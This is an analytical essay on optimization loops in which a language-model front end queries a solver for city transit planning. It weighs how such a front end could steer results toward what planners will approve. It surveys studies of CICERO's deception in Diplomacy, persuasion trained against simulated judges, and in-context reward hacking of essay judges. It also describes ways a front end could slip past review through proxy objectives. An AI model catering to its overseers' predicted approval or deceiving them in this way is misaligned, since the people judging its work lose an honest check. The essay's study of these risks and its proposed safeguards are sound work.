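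Another approach places the judge inside the search. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, use Bayesian optimization, a method for problems in which each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next trial. In each round, the optimizer proposes settings and an experiment measures their outcomes. A language model asks the decision maker a few questions and uses the written answers to label which of two outcomes that person would prefer, for many pairs. The optimizer then fits a function g to the labels, assuming that

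Pr(y preferred to y′) = Φ((g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2 λ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ measures how noisy the labels are. If g rates two outcomes equally, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as the difference grows. The next proposals are settings that g rates as promising.

This resembles the separated design, because the language model interprets people and a conventional optimizer searches. But g predicts what a person will prefer, so the optimizer is no more human-blind than a solver trained on which answers the front end accepts. In the transit example, the equivalent would be a solver whose objective in each round is a function fitted to the planners' reactions.

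The method performed well on ten test problems, including car crash safety and indoor climate. One written answer per round could match or beat 8 to 16 exact scores or pairwise comparisons, especially in early rounds. But Kobalczyk and colleagues tested it only with simulated decision makers. The noise term accounts for random labelling errors but not systematic ones. If the language model consistently overrated tidy maps, g would learn that bias as if it were the planners' preference, and the optimizer would favor tidy maps.

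### A simulated person as judge

Both ParetoChat's tests and LILO's used a language model to play the user. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin's *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) did so on a larger scale, with thousands of conversations about San Francisco school schedules between simulated decision makers and a front end with access to a solver. The results showed that testing whole conversations is important when assessing such systems. This is a sensible use of simulated people, since developers can repeat the same conversation many times without giving anyone a bad schedule.

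If the same technique is used inside a working loop, the front end tries each network on a simulated planner first, and the real planners see only the networks that the simulated one accepts. The simulation may also be a poor substitute for them. In the main experiments of all three studies, the same language model played both the front end and the user. A simulated planner built this way may approve whatever the front end already rates as good, and it is likely to miss the same flaws.

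A better simulation would avoid this echo but would also be a better practice target. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built simulated judges from equations that describe how people revise their beliefs. One of the equations, Grether's α-β model, is a modified version of Bayes' rule:

belief after evidence ∝ (likelihood of the evidence)^β × (prior belief)^α.

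With α = β = 1, it is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a planner thinks a network is equally likely to be good or bad, then sees a chart that is three times as likely for a good network as for a bad one. A Bayesian planner's belief that the network is good rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A planner with β = 2 overreacts and reaches 0.9, while one with β = 0.5 reaches only about 0.63. A persuader who knows the planner's β can decide whether one attractive chart is enough to persuade them.

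Cheng and colleagues tested this with criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's historical criminal court. A prosecutor tried to win a conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty. Small language models trained against varied simulated judges moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% further than models trained only against Bayesian judges, even when the audience was a different model, GPT-5-mini. The gain is modest and was measured with language models playing the court, so its effect on planners is uncertain. But it indicates that practising on realistic simulated people can teach a system to persuade people as well as serve them.

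### Answers that nobody reviews

In the last type of loop, the system acts on each answer without a person reviewing it first, sometimes because decisions come too fast for review. Just Eat Takeaway's live system assigns orders to couriers on a regular schedule, using weights or priorities that people set in advance. This objective is fixed and doesn't include predicted approval. The company can check the results only after the couriers have made the trips.

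Ceyhan plans to bring predicted approval into this loop. Managers would use ParetoChat on past or invented cases, software would infer their preferences from the logs, and the live optimizer would apply those preferences without asking them again. In the live system, a fitted model would represent the person who judged each answer in the conversation. This could be a convenient way to set weights, and the company could still publish and inspect them. But any error in the inferred preferences would affect every assignment until somebody noticed.

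The feedback such a loop receives then matters. If a transit loop revises the timetable every night and receives the measured journey times, it has a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion. If it receives the number of complaints instead, the easiest way to reduce that number may be to move delays to districts whose residents rarely complain.

### What a certificate settles

The defence of the separated design is stronger when the solver's answer comes with a certificate, a record that lets a small program confirm the answer without repeating the search or consulting anyone's opinion. Suppose a small bus costs €2,000 a day and carries one unit of passengers, and a large one costs €3,000 and carries two. The city needs at least 10 buses and at least 14 units of capacity. With s small buses and l large ones, the problem is to

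minimize 2s + 3l, subject to s + l ≥ 10 and s + 2l ≥ 14.

The solver returns six small buses and four large ones, at a cost of 24 thousand euros. Its certificate shows that this is the lowest possible cost: adding the two constraints gives 2s + 3l ≥ 24, and the left side is the cost, so no plan that meets both requirements can cost less. Checking this takes a few seconds, however long the search took. The certificate for a real network is much longer, since it divides the possibilities into many cases and gives a bound for each, but every step is equally mechanical. Not every solver produces a certificate, and a heuristic optimizer like the one in the courier case does not guarantee an optimal plan, so it has nothing to certify.

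A certificate resists the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant described, in which human approval loses value under selection because some bad networks can pass. If the checker is correct, no suboptimal answer can pass, so searching harder for answers that pass cannot weaken the check. This holds even though the checker uses the same cost function as the solver and so is not independent in their sense.

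The certainty applies only to the query. If the morning rush needs 18 units of capacity and the front end wrote 14, the certificate for the cheaper plan is still valid. Certificates also don't show which answer to select, so network C could have come with a valid certificate.

Certificates therefore help most in the single-answer loop, especially if the planners or an independent engineer can read the query. In a loop that compares several answers, the planners could set the rule for choosing among them before the search begins, such as lowest total travel time. A program could then check that each answer solves its query and that the planners receive the network that ranks best under the rule. The rule could still be a bad one, but the front end could no longer choose a network by predicting what the planners will like.

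### Whether structure matters more than the parts

In their May 2026 position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues go further than the proofs that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. They argue that the safety of systems of interacting language models depends mainly on which agent sees which outputs, in what order, and how the system combines them, rather than on the models' size or training.

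The evidence from Bajaj and colleagues comes from 5,760 invented loan applications. Four language-model agents with fixed instructions acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement, each agent read the opinions of those before it and the last made the decision. According to the appendix, the approval rate for the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% across all 24 possible orders of the agents. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the range was 71.5% to 93.2%. The main text gives narrower ranges, from 67% to above 95% for small models and a spread of 14 points for large ones, and does not explain the difference.

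The larger models' agents also agreed with each other in over 99.9% of cases and corrected under 0.1% of errors, while the small model's agents agreed in about 90% of cases and corrected about 20% of errors. In the other arrangement, the agents gave their opinions independently and a judge model made the decision. This removed the effect of order, but the small judge approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores, while the large judge approved 75% of low-credit applicants and 90% of high-credit ones.

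That last comparison weakens the claim that structure matters more than the components, since the same arrangement failed with one model and worked reasonably well with another. The range of results across speaking orders is better evidence for it, because only the order changed. But the four roles have different priorities, so it's unsurprising that the outcome depends on whether the risk manager speaks first.

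The experiments also differ from the transit loop in that every agent is a language model and no solver takes part. The failures arise when one agent defers to another's confident reasoning. A solver does not take reasoning as input, and an exact solver returns an equally good answer to the same query whoever sent it. Deference could still arise between the front end and a simulated planner, or another model that reviews the front end's work. The paper's remark that a judge is "not an external auditor but another agent with privileged access" seems right for that part of the loop.

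The experimental method transfers better than the results. An engineer could run the same front end, solver, city and request under each of the first four passing rules in the table, and record how often planners approve the final network and how long journeys take in a traffic simulator that none of the loops has used. If the loop with the front end as judge won approval more often than the single-answer loop but produced longer journeys, the passing rule would be responsible, because nothing else had changed.

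## Who writes the queries and what a query can say about people

The single-answer loop protects the planners only if its query is faithful to their request. If the front end writes a prediction of their approval into the objective, the solver searches directly for answers they are predicted to approve, and no later selection among answers is needed. How much a front end can do this depends on which parts of the query it is allowed to write. The table orders five arrangements by how much the front end's human model can influence the search, from least to most.

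| Who writes the query | What the front end can change | Who chooses the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A human expert | Nothing | The expert, on the city's instructions |
| The user, on a fixed form | Nothing | The designer of the form, while the user fills in the numbers |
| A front end that sets weights | The balance among listed objectives | The operator lists the objectives, and the front end decides how much each counts |
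| A front end that builds the problem | The options, their scores and some limits | Largely the front end, from what the user has written |
| A front end that writes code | Anything the solver accepts | The front end, unless somebody reads the code |

The order ranks query writers by their opportunity to cater to the council, whether or not they use it. An engineer who writes queries by hand may still do so, and a form's designer may have built in a bonus for every glass shelter. But a form is the same for every city, so one careful reading covers all its later uses. A front end writes a new query for each request, so each query has to be read separately.

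### Setting weights

ParetoChat, Ceyhan's interface, belongs in the third row. Its language model can set delivery time's share of the total to 80%, but it cannot add an objective such as the manager's satisfaction, because the operator lists the objectives in advance.

This limit still leaves the model some freedom, because it may also set upper and lower bounds on each objective. In Ceyhan's example conversation, the user found one plan too expensive and asked for something in between. The model sensibly restricted the search to costs from €9,000 to €25,000 and delivery times from 34 to 36 minutes, and the solver returned a plan costing €14,000 with a delivery time of 35 minutes.

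In the transit example, however, a bound can undo the protection that weighted sums gave the residents. Design D, with 4 units of time saved and 7.5 of visible amenities, never has the highest weighted sum. Suppose the front end requires at least 3 units of time saved and then maximizes amenities. This rules out design C, and D beats B on amenities by 7.5 to 7. The planners get their favourite, which is worth 5.5 points less to residents than B. A designer who adds a feature to the query language, the set of problems the front end may send, should work out which new answers it makes possible.

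Other interfaces give the language model more freedom. Ceyhan's survey covers OptiGuide, a 2023 system that turns a what-if question about a supply chain into executable code, runs a solver and interprets the output. It also covers a system that lets user feedback change the objectives and constraints of a delivery network. OR-Clarify, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether an agent asks about missing business rules or silently assumes them. Silent assumptions matter in the transit case because they come from the front end's human model. If the planners never defined "the poorer districts", a front end might choose them by income or infer which districts this office has in mind.

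### A travel planner that scores the sights

Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, gave a language model most of the freedom in the fourth row. They call the task problem instantiation, which means listing the options a solver may choose from and attaching numbers to them. In its simplest form, their problem is to

maximize Σ xᵢ v(i), subject to Σ xᵢ c(i) ≤ θ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the solver picks option i and 0 if it does not, v(i) is the option's value to the user, c(i) is what the option uses up, and θ is the limit.

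Their main application is a day of sightseeing on foot. Here v(i) is a preference score from 0 to 10, c(i) is the time needed to walk to a place and visit it, and θ is the length of the day. Further constraints make the chosen walks a single round trip, and the objective subtracts a small penalty for each hour, to separate routes with similar scores. The system works as follows:

1. The user names a city and describes their tastes. GPT-4 suggests places, with reasons, and the system marks them on a map.
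2. The user copies the places they like into a list and writes what they want from the day, such as history or short visits.
3. GPT-4 gives each place a preference score and a visiting time.
4. Google Maps supplies the walking times, and the user enters the time limit.
5. Gurobi, a commercial solver, finds the best route. The user can change the list or the description and run it again.

Kuroki and colleagues distinguish "estimands", which the language model has to estimate, from "observables", whose exact values come from a tool or the user. The time limit is an observable. The scores, which set how much each of the user's chosen places counts, are estimands, so the solver maximizes the language model's estimate of what the user will like.

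Twelve people compared LAPPI with two other tools. Each person planned one day of 7 to 10 hours in each of three cities they had never visited, with 20 minutes and a different tool for each city. One of the other tools was a version of LAPPI in which two copies of GPT-4 suggested places independently, and the other was Google Maps with optional use of Google Search and ChatGPT. The participants then rated 11 statements from 1 to 7.

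Both versions of LAPPI scored significantly higher than the ordinary tools on efficiency, ease, the fit of the suggested places, confidence in the plan and the rationality of the route, but not on whether the final plan reflected the participant's preferences. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, participants became more confident in their plans without rating them detectably closer to what they wanted. If planners react to a transit loop in the same way, their confidence will be a poor guide to whether the query captured their wishes.

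Kuroki and colleagues also compared the routes. GPT-4, acting as its own solver, received the same 24 problems as the two LAPPI versions combined.

| | LAPPI, one model | LAPPI, two models | Ordinary tools | GPT-4 as solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans within the time limit | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 23 of 24 |
| Average total preference score | 38.8 | 36.5 | not measured | 27.9 |
| Average number of places visited | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

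The solver searched better than GPT-4 did. But the total score adds up GPT-4's estimates, so a high total doesn't show that a visitor would enjoy the day. Whether a plan fits the time limit also depends on how long GPT-4 allowed for each visit, and nobody walked the routes. If GPT-4 allowed one hour for a museum that takes three, the plan would meet the time limit but the visitor would still be late.

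The same method could pick bus lines. Suppose a city has €6 million to spend on a hospital shuttle and a night bus, which cost €3 million each, or a waterfront line, which costs €5 million. If the front end scores the shuttle 6, the night bus 5 and the waterfront line 10, the solver picks the shuttle and the night bus, whose total of 11 beats 10. If the front end lowers the night bus to 3 because it predicts that office workers will hardly notice it, the pair totals 9 and the solver picks the waterfront line. The solver can prove either answer optimal for the scores it receives, and the front end can change the answer with a single query.

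Kuroki and colleagues want to go further and let the language model write constraints. It would turn a remark about an early lunch into a limit on arrival times, and a worry about money into a budget with estimated spending. Their reason is that users don't know what kind of mathematical problem the designer chose, so a request that sounds like a small change may be one the system cannot handle. The same problem would arise in a planning office, so commercial products will probably move towards the bottom of the table of authors.

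### How people get into an integer program

A trip table contains the same number of passengers whatever network the solver considers, but a front end that can write constraints can also give the solver a formula for how people will react to each network. The solver then searches over predicted reactions. It is still human-blind by the definition used here, because its code has not changed and the human model is in the query.

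Optimization researchers have a general method for this. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) writes the problem as

minimize c·x + d·y, subject to linear limits on x and y, and y = f(x),

where x is the plan, f is a trained neural network with fixed weights, y is its prediction, and c and d are prices. The difficulty is the condition y = f(x). A standard integer-programming solver accepts only linear equations and inequalities, and a neural network is not linear, so the modeller has to rebuild the network one unit at a time.

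A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs, outputs the sum if it is positive, and outputs 0 otherwise. Suppose one such unit predicts the number of people who board in a district each hour when x buses run, where x is a whole number from 0 to 6:

output = max(0, 30x − 60).

With two buses an hour or fewer, nobody bothers to ride. Each further bus attracts 30 passengers. *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning* (2023) describes an encoding that splits the sum into a positive part p and a negative part q, and adds a variable z that must be 0 or 1. For this unit it becomes:

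- p − q = 30x − 60
- 0 ≤ p ≤ 120z
- 0 ≤ q ≤ 60(1 − z)

The numbers 120 and 60 are the largest values p and q can need, and p is the unit's output. With four buses, the sum is 60. If z were 0, p would have to be 0 and q −60, which would violate the third line. So z is 1, q is 0 and p is 60. With one bus, the sum is −30. If z were 1, q would have to be 0 and p −30, which would violate the second line. So z is 0 and p is 0. The constraints reproduce the unit exactly, and the solver can search over every value of x and prove its answer optimal.

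Writing a neural network into the query adds at least one yes-or-no variable for each unit. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* warns that these variables can make the search unmanageable even for networks of moderate size, so nobody could encode a modern language model this way. The solver can treat the network as a black box and use only its predictions, but then it can no longer guarantee that its answer meets the constraints. A front end could instead rate a few thousand sample transit networks by predicted approval, train a small neural network on those ratings, and write that network into the query. Three layers of 50 units would add about 150 yes-or-no variables.

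Engineers can already buy or download the tools. *PySCIPOpt-ML* (Turner, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023) presents open-source software that automatically writes trained predictors into integer programs. Recent versions of Gurobi detect blocks of constraints that represent neural networks and use this information to speed up the search. Research on the underlying methods dates back to at least 2018, when Fischetti and Jo published on deep networks and integer optimization and *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* appeared. Most of this literature has nothing to do with manipulation. For example, the work cited in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) includes molecular design and planning under uncertainty. But the constraints have the same form whether f predicts a molecule's properties or a councillor's vote.

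Searching over a predictor is riskier than consulting it once. Suppose a ridership model badly overrates one transit network in a million. A planner who asks about a single network will almost never encounter that error, but a solver that maximizes predicted ridership will tend to find it. The city will at least discover the mistake when few people ride the buses. If the model instead predicts the planners' approval, an accurate model is more dangerous than an inaccurate one, because the planners will accept the networks it produces whether or not they are good, but would reject those from an inaccurate model.

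### A solver that chooses the tone of voice

In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024), Gemp, Patel and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, gave the solver a game that consisted entirely of a conversation. A move is an instruction to a language model, such as to write in an assertive tone. The model writes the message, another language model replies under its own instruction, and a third model reads the finished conversation and decides each player's payoff.

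The solver runs counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm for games with hidden information, on the resulting tree of moves and payoffs. On each pass, the algorithm calculates how much better each player would have done with a different move at each decision point, and shifts towards the moves that would have done better. After many passes, it approximates an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain much by changing strategy. The language model then writes the real message using the instruction the solver selected.

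Nothing in the algorithm refers to people. The language models supply all the information about how a speaker will react, so this case belongs in the fourth row of the table of authors, applied to conversation. Gemp and colleagues measured the effect on 200 generated games in each of three domains, using the larger of two versions of Google's PaLM 2 language model.

| Domain | What the solver chooses | Gain from switching to the solver's advice | Gain still available from abandoning it |
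|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | An appeal to logic, character or emotion | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | The day to propose | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | The tone of the message | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The first column of figures shows what one player gains by adopting the advice when both start without it. The last column shows what one player gains by ignoring the advice when both start out following it. Adopting the advice helped in every domain, and ignoring it gained little. In the debates, a language model judged each argument as 0 or 1, so the solver searched for the style of argument that a predicted judge would reward.

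The list of moves could grow. In the fruit-trading game, the solver began with calm, assertive, submissive and unspecified tones, and played "submissive" most often. Gemp and colleagues suggest that this might exploit the other model by making it feel responsible or inclined to be fair. They then ran another algorithm that repeatedly samples new instructions and adds whichever does best against the current equilibrium. It added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". A front end allowed to add instructions this way could expand its query language while the loop runs.

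These results do not show that the method works on people. The players were language models, and Gemp and colleagues doubt that such models reason well enough to support conclusions about real interactions. In the debate domain, a separate model recognized the speaker's assigned style in only 75 of 100 cases. The game trees also take a lot of computation to build. To avoid solving each game from scratch, the researchers trained a small network to imitate the solver's choices. Given a choice between the imitator and an unguided model, players chose the imitator about 76% of the time in fruit trading, but only 44% in scheduling.

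Later work has moved from choosing among instructions to training the speaker. Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained persuaders against simulated judges with realistic errors in their beliefs. This removes the separate solver, which was the part of the system an inspector could most easily read.

### CICERO and the planner that predicted people

Two years before the DeepMind study, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) described CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory, negotiating in private and making non-binding promises before they all move at once. CICERO joined a language model to a planning program, so it superficially resembles the separated design, but its planner used predictions of human play from the start.

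Meta's *CICERO* (2022) explains that a cooperative game requires a model of what people will actually do, rather than what copies of the program would do. An earlier agent that learned only by playing against itself did badly in games with several people because it did not follow the conventions that human allies expect.

The planner started from τ, a policy learned by imitating human players. It assumed that each player wants to win but does not stray far from human habits. In each step of its calculation, the predicted probability of an action a is

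π(a) proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the expected value of the action to that player and λ sets how strongly habit counts. Suppose people in a certain position keep a promise 80% of the time, and breaking it would gain them one unit of value. With λ = 1, the predicted chance that they keep it falls to about 60%. With λ = 0.25, it falls to about 7%. A very large λ returns the original 80%.

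CICERO then worked out its own best reply to these predictions. For each conversation, it also chose an action for the other player, picking the one that was best for CICERO among those the player seemed likely to take. The language model, which Meta had trained further on dialogue from human games, wrote messages to fit both actions. Finally, the planner estimated how every player would behave after each candidate message and discarded messages that lowered the value of CICERO's intended move. In 127 test situations, experts preferred the messages that passed this filter 62% of the time.

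CICERO's coupling is by design, since its planner searches for moves and messages based on their predicted effect on people. The rules of the game fixed the goal, so it was clear what CICERO was optimizing. It played 40 online games against 82 people, who did not know that one opponent was a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the human players.

Whether CICERO deceived the people it played with is disputed. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their controls made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", because it wrote its messages to match the move it intended at the time. *AI Deception* (2023) rejects this description. It describes a game in which CICERO, playing France, conspired with Germany to trick England. CICERO convinced England that it was protecting the North Sea, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. The survey also cites a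 broken agreement with Russia, and concludes that CICERO engaged in premeditated deception and told "bald-faced lies".

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 new games that CICERO played with 69 human players, who knew that a machine was taking part. CICERO won 20. The players suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO and 7.1% of those from other people. But when the researchers compared promised moves with actual ones, they found that CICERO had broken a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke commitments to CICERO in 1.2% of theirs and to each other in 1.5%.

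The measurement is rough because only about half of the broken commitments that the researchers' software flagged were real, and the software could not detect a betrayed alliance that involved no specific move. It also could not show whether CICERO intended to keep a promise when it made it. CICERO revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and break it minutes later. The examples in *AI Deception* show that the controls did not prevent deception. The rates suggest that CICERO deceived no more often than its opponents, which is a low standard in Diplomacy.

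Wongkamjan and colleagues also found that CICERO won mainly through its moves. Its suggestions changed a person's plan 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions between people. When copies of CICERO played each other, the best form of communication added about 0.2 territories, a difference that could be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In 2022, then, CICERO combined a strong planner and a good model of people with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that was weak at persuasion. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters, so a modern front end would give the same planner a skill that CICERO lacked.

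### Three remedies and the problem of passenger demand

Designers can restrict the query language, have people review the queries, or ban variables that represent people. Passenger demand is a difficult case for all three approaches, because it is a prediction about people and a transit query is useless without it.

Under a restricted query language, the city publishes a list of what a query may contain. The variables are streets and vehicles, and the objectives are travel time, cost and walking distance. The permitted constraints include the budget, a direct connection between two named places and the time of the last bus. The front end may choose from the list and fill in numbers, but may not add variables or formulas. This blocks an embedded approval model, because encoding even one unit requires extra variables such as p, q and z. A rule that only prohibited neural networks would be weaker,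 since the encoding consists of ordinary linear constraints that a front end could rearrange to avoid recognition.

The city supplies the trip table that sets demand in such a system, and the front end cannot edit it. A front end limited to the list can still give visible amenities three times the weight of time, if amenities are on the list. If the planners want to keep a line out of the cemetery and the list has no suitable constraint, somebody has to extend the list, which causes a delay. Kuroki and colleagues hope to avoid this delay by letting the language model write constraints itself.

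A planner can review three weights, but not the thousands of numbers in a full transit query. Separating estimands from observables could shorten the review. Street lengths and vehicle costs come from records, and the budget comes from the council. If software attaches a source to every number, the reviewer can concentrate on those that the front end estimated. In the waterfront line example, those would be three scores, and a reviewer might well ask why the night bus received only a 3.

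Demand figures are harder to review. If the front end estimates 440 daily trips from a councillor's district where a careful forecast would give 400, the figure looks plausible, and a few dozen such figures could change a line's route. The city can prevent this by taking the whole demand table from a forecast finished before the conversation began. An engineer with no vote on the network would also be a better reviewer than a planner who will later vote on it. The front end has been predicting that planner's reactions, so it could write a query the planner finds reasonable.

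A complete ban on variables that stand for people would remove the trip table, and the solver's objective would then no longer favor serving a district of 20,000 residents better than an industrial estate with 50. A narrower ban could allow fixed predictions, such as the trip table, and forbid formulas that respond to the plan, such as max(0, 30x − 60). But passengers do respond to service, so a city that adopted the narrower ban would tend to undervalue frequent service. Suppose the district currently has three buses an hour and 30 boardings. With a fixed table, the solver counts 30 passengers whether it runs one bus or six. With the formula, it counts none for one bus and 120 for six.

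A better rule would allow queries to predict how passengers will respond, but not how anyone who judges the network will respond. The city wants people to ride, and it can count the passengers once the buses run. It relies on the planners' judgement to catch bad networks, and would lose that check if the solver optimized for their approval. A front end could still evade the rule with a proxy, such as a bonus for planted stops near the town hall, so the city would also need the behavioural tests in which an engineer changes the planners' tastes and checks whether the queries change.

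Even a query that follows this rule can lead to people being treated badly. Suppose a poor district has 100 passengers an hour who own no cars and will ride as long as one bus an hour runs. A richer district follows the formula above, and the city has seven buses an hour to divide between the two. A solver that maximizes ridership gives the poor district one bus and the richer one six, for a total of 220 passengers. Giving the poor district four buses and the richer one three would bring the total to only 130. The solver gives the worst service to the people with no alternative because they will ride anyway, and it does this without any model of the planners.

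The query has the wrong goal because it maximizes ridership, while the planners asked for short journeys and a network that does not leave out the poorer districts. If the council chose to maximize ridership after a public debate, that is a policy voters can oppose. If the front end substituted ridership because large passenger numbers impress councils, its human model has directed the search. The query would be identical in both cases, so a reviewer also needs a record of who chose the objective and why.

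## How many rounds the loop runs

A city that has restricted the query language and appointed a reviewer could also limit how often the front end queries the solver, for instance to five rounds per request. This is easy to enforce because the program that passes the queries can count them. Whether the limit protects the planners depends on how much steering is possible in five rounds.

### Measuring selection in bits

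Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed a measure of steering. It is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes divided by the number that the optimizer would rank at least as high as the one it achieved, and its unit is the selection bit. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an optimizer gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight rank at least that high, so it scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Picking the best of N candidates scores log₂ N bits.

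The measure reflects how rare an outcome is, not how good or bad it is. *How to measure optimisation power* makes this point about a solution that is far harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A few bits can also be enough to do harm if one of the candidates is already harmful. In the three-design example, the front end sent three neutral queries and kept network C. This took only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the residents lost 17 points.

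Two simple bounds apply to the loop. One limits what the front end can learn from the solver. If each answer is one of N possible networks, k rounds can produce at most Nᵏ different sequences of answers, so the front end receives at most

log₂ Nᵏ = k log₂ N bits.

With N = 1,000 possible networks and k = 5 rounds, the bound is about 50 bits. A solver that can return any of 10¹² networks could convey about 200 bits in the same five rounds. The bound applies however the front end uses the information, whether to write the next query, to choose which facts to mention to the planners, or to prepare for a later conversation.

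The other bound limits selection among answers. Suppose the front end fixes five queries in advance, without using any prediction of approval, and then only picks among the answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being a bad network that the planners would like, the chance that at least one of the five is such a network is at most 5%. The front end can't present one more often than that, even if it picks one whenever it can. Its choice therefore multiplies the chance by at most five, or about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5).

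*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a related limit for language models that generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The KL divergence, an average measure of how far the selection moves the distribution of answers away from the original one, is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 1.2 bits for n = 5. The theorem assumes that the answers are independent samples from the same model, which a solver's answers to five different queries are not, so the cruder limit of 2.3 bits is safer for the transit loop.

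### What one query can do

Neither bound applies if a query contains a model of how the planners will respond, because the solver then does the selecting. If it covers 10¹² candidate networks and returns the one with the highest predicted approval, it applies about 40 selection bits in a single round. A front end that could only choose among the answers to fixed queries would need about a trillion rounds to do the same. A limit on rounds therefore bounds the hazard only if the contents of queries are also limited.

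Restricting the query language also limits how much selection the front end can apply, however many rounds the loop runs. If the language contains M queries and the front end must present one of the solver's answers, the final network is one of at most M. For example, three objectives with whole-number weights from 0 to 9 give 1,000 combinations, so the choice among them applies at most 10 bits of selection. As with the five fixed queries, this limit is reassuring only if few of the 1,000 answers are bad networks that look good. With a language this small, a designer could have the solver answer every query beforehand and inspect the results.

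### Fixed and adaptive queries

A front end that receives each answer before it writes the next query can do much more with five queries than one that writes all five in advance. Suppose the front end sets a weight between 0 and 1 on visible amenities, and a higher weight always gives prettier stops and longer journeys. It predicts that the planners will reject any network with an average journey above 40 minutes and, among the rest, prefer the one with the most shelters. It is therefore looking for the highest weight that keeps the average at or below 40 minutes.

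The front end tries a weight of 0.5, and the solver returns a network with an average of 37 minutes. That is too low, so the target weight is above 0.5. It then tries 0.75 and gets 44 minutes, which is too high, so the target weight is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each round halves the range, so five rounds narrow it to 1/32 of its original width. Five evenly spaced queries chosen in advance would only divide the range into six parts. Matching five adaptive rounds would take 31 fixed queries, and matching ten would take 1,023.

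The planners might have asked for as many shelters as a 40-minute average allows. The front end would then be following their instruction, and the adaptive search would just be a quick way to carry it out. The case is different if the front end inferred on its own that 40 minutes is the most these planners will tolerate. The search also doesn't always need five rounds. If the query language lets the front end cap the average journey time, it can reach the same network in one round.

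*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 1999) examines how measuring a system relates to controlling it. An open-loop controller follows a plan fixed in advance, while a closed-loop controller adjusts to what it measures. Each bit a closed-loop controller gathers lets it reduce the system's entropy, or unpredictability, by at most one bit more than open-loop control could. The search for the weight reaches this limit, since five answers of "too long" or "short enough" carry five bits and narrow the range by a factor of 2⁵.

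The limit concerns unpredictability, and even a single bit can matter a great deal by other measures. A six-digit code holds only about 20 bits, but somebody who learns it can open the account it protects and send any message from it. Similarly, the front end might learn from one answer that the budget leaves room for a tram, or from one remark that the committee chair never opens the cost appendix.

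The figure of 50 bits counts only the solver's answers, so it leaves out remarks of that kind. If the planners reply to each network, the front end also receives information every round about what they notice and overlook. It can learn from these replies which networks will get past them, while the solver's answers show only which networks are possible in the city.

### Who decides when to stop

Instead of running for a fixed number of rounds, the front end could continue until it predicts that the planners will be satisfied. If one answer in a thousand meets that standard and the queries are no better than random tries, the loop will run for about 1,000 rounds on average. Stopping at the first success then applies about 10 bits of selection, even though the rule isn't written as a choice among answers.

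*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes this problem in language-model agents that work for long periods and judge for themselves when they have finished. It treats the agent's judgment that it has finished as a proxy for success, which the agent can learn to satisfy without succeeding, and notes that earlier research on faulty rewards had paid little attention to the stopping condition. The obvious remedy in the transit loop is to stop when the planners decide or after a preset number of rounds, rather than leaving the decision to the front end.

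### Experiments with repeated feedback

Evidence on what happens over successive rounds comes from experiments on language models in feedback loops, not on solvers. In most of these experiments, a model revises or selects text to raise its score from an imperfect judge, and the researchers compare that score with a better measure of quality.

In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a language model rewrote tweets over several rounds to increase engagement. The tweets became more engaging, as measured with simulated readers, but also more toxic. The engagement score did not include toxicity, so nothing in the loop limited it.

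Pan and colleagues looked instead for a gap between a judge's score and human opinion on the same criteria. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of a language model judged each essay against a written guide and gave advice, and another copy rewrote the essay. The researchers then paid 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same guide. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

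With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A third copy of the model, which scored each essay without seeing the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. So the model could judge the essays reasonably well, but not after taking part in the rewriting.

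The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. The gap was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same history, and it was larger when they shared three rounds than when they shared one. When they saw different amounts, the gap was not statistically significant. This suggests an easy precaution for a loop with a simulated planner, which is to start a fresh copy of the planner for every network and not show it the conversation.

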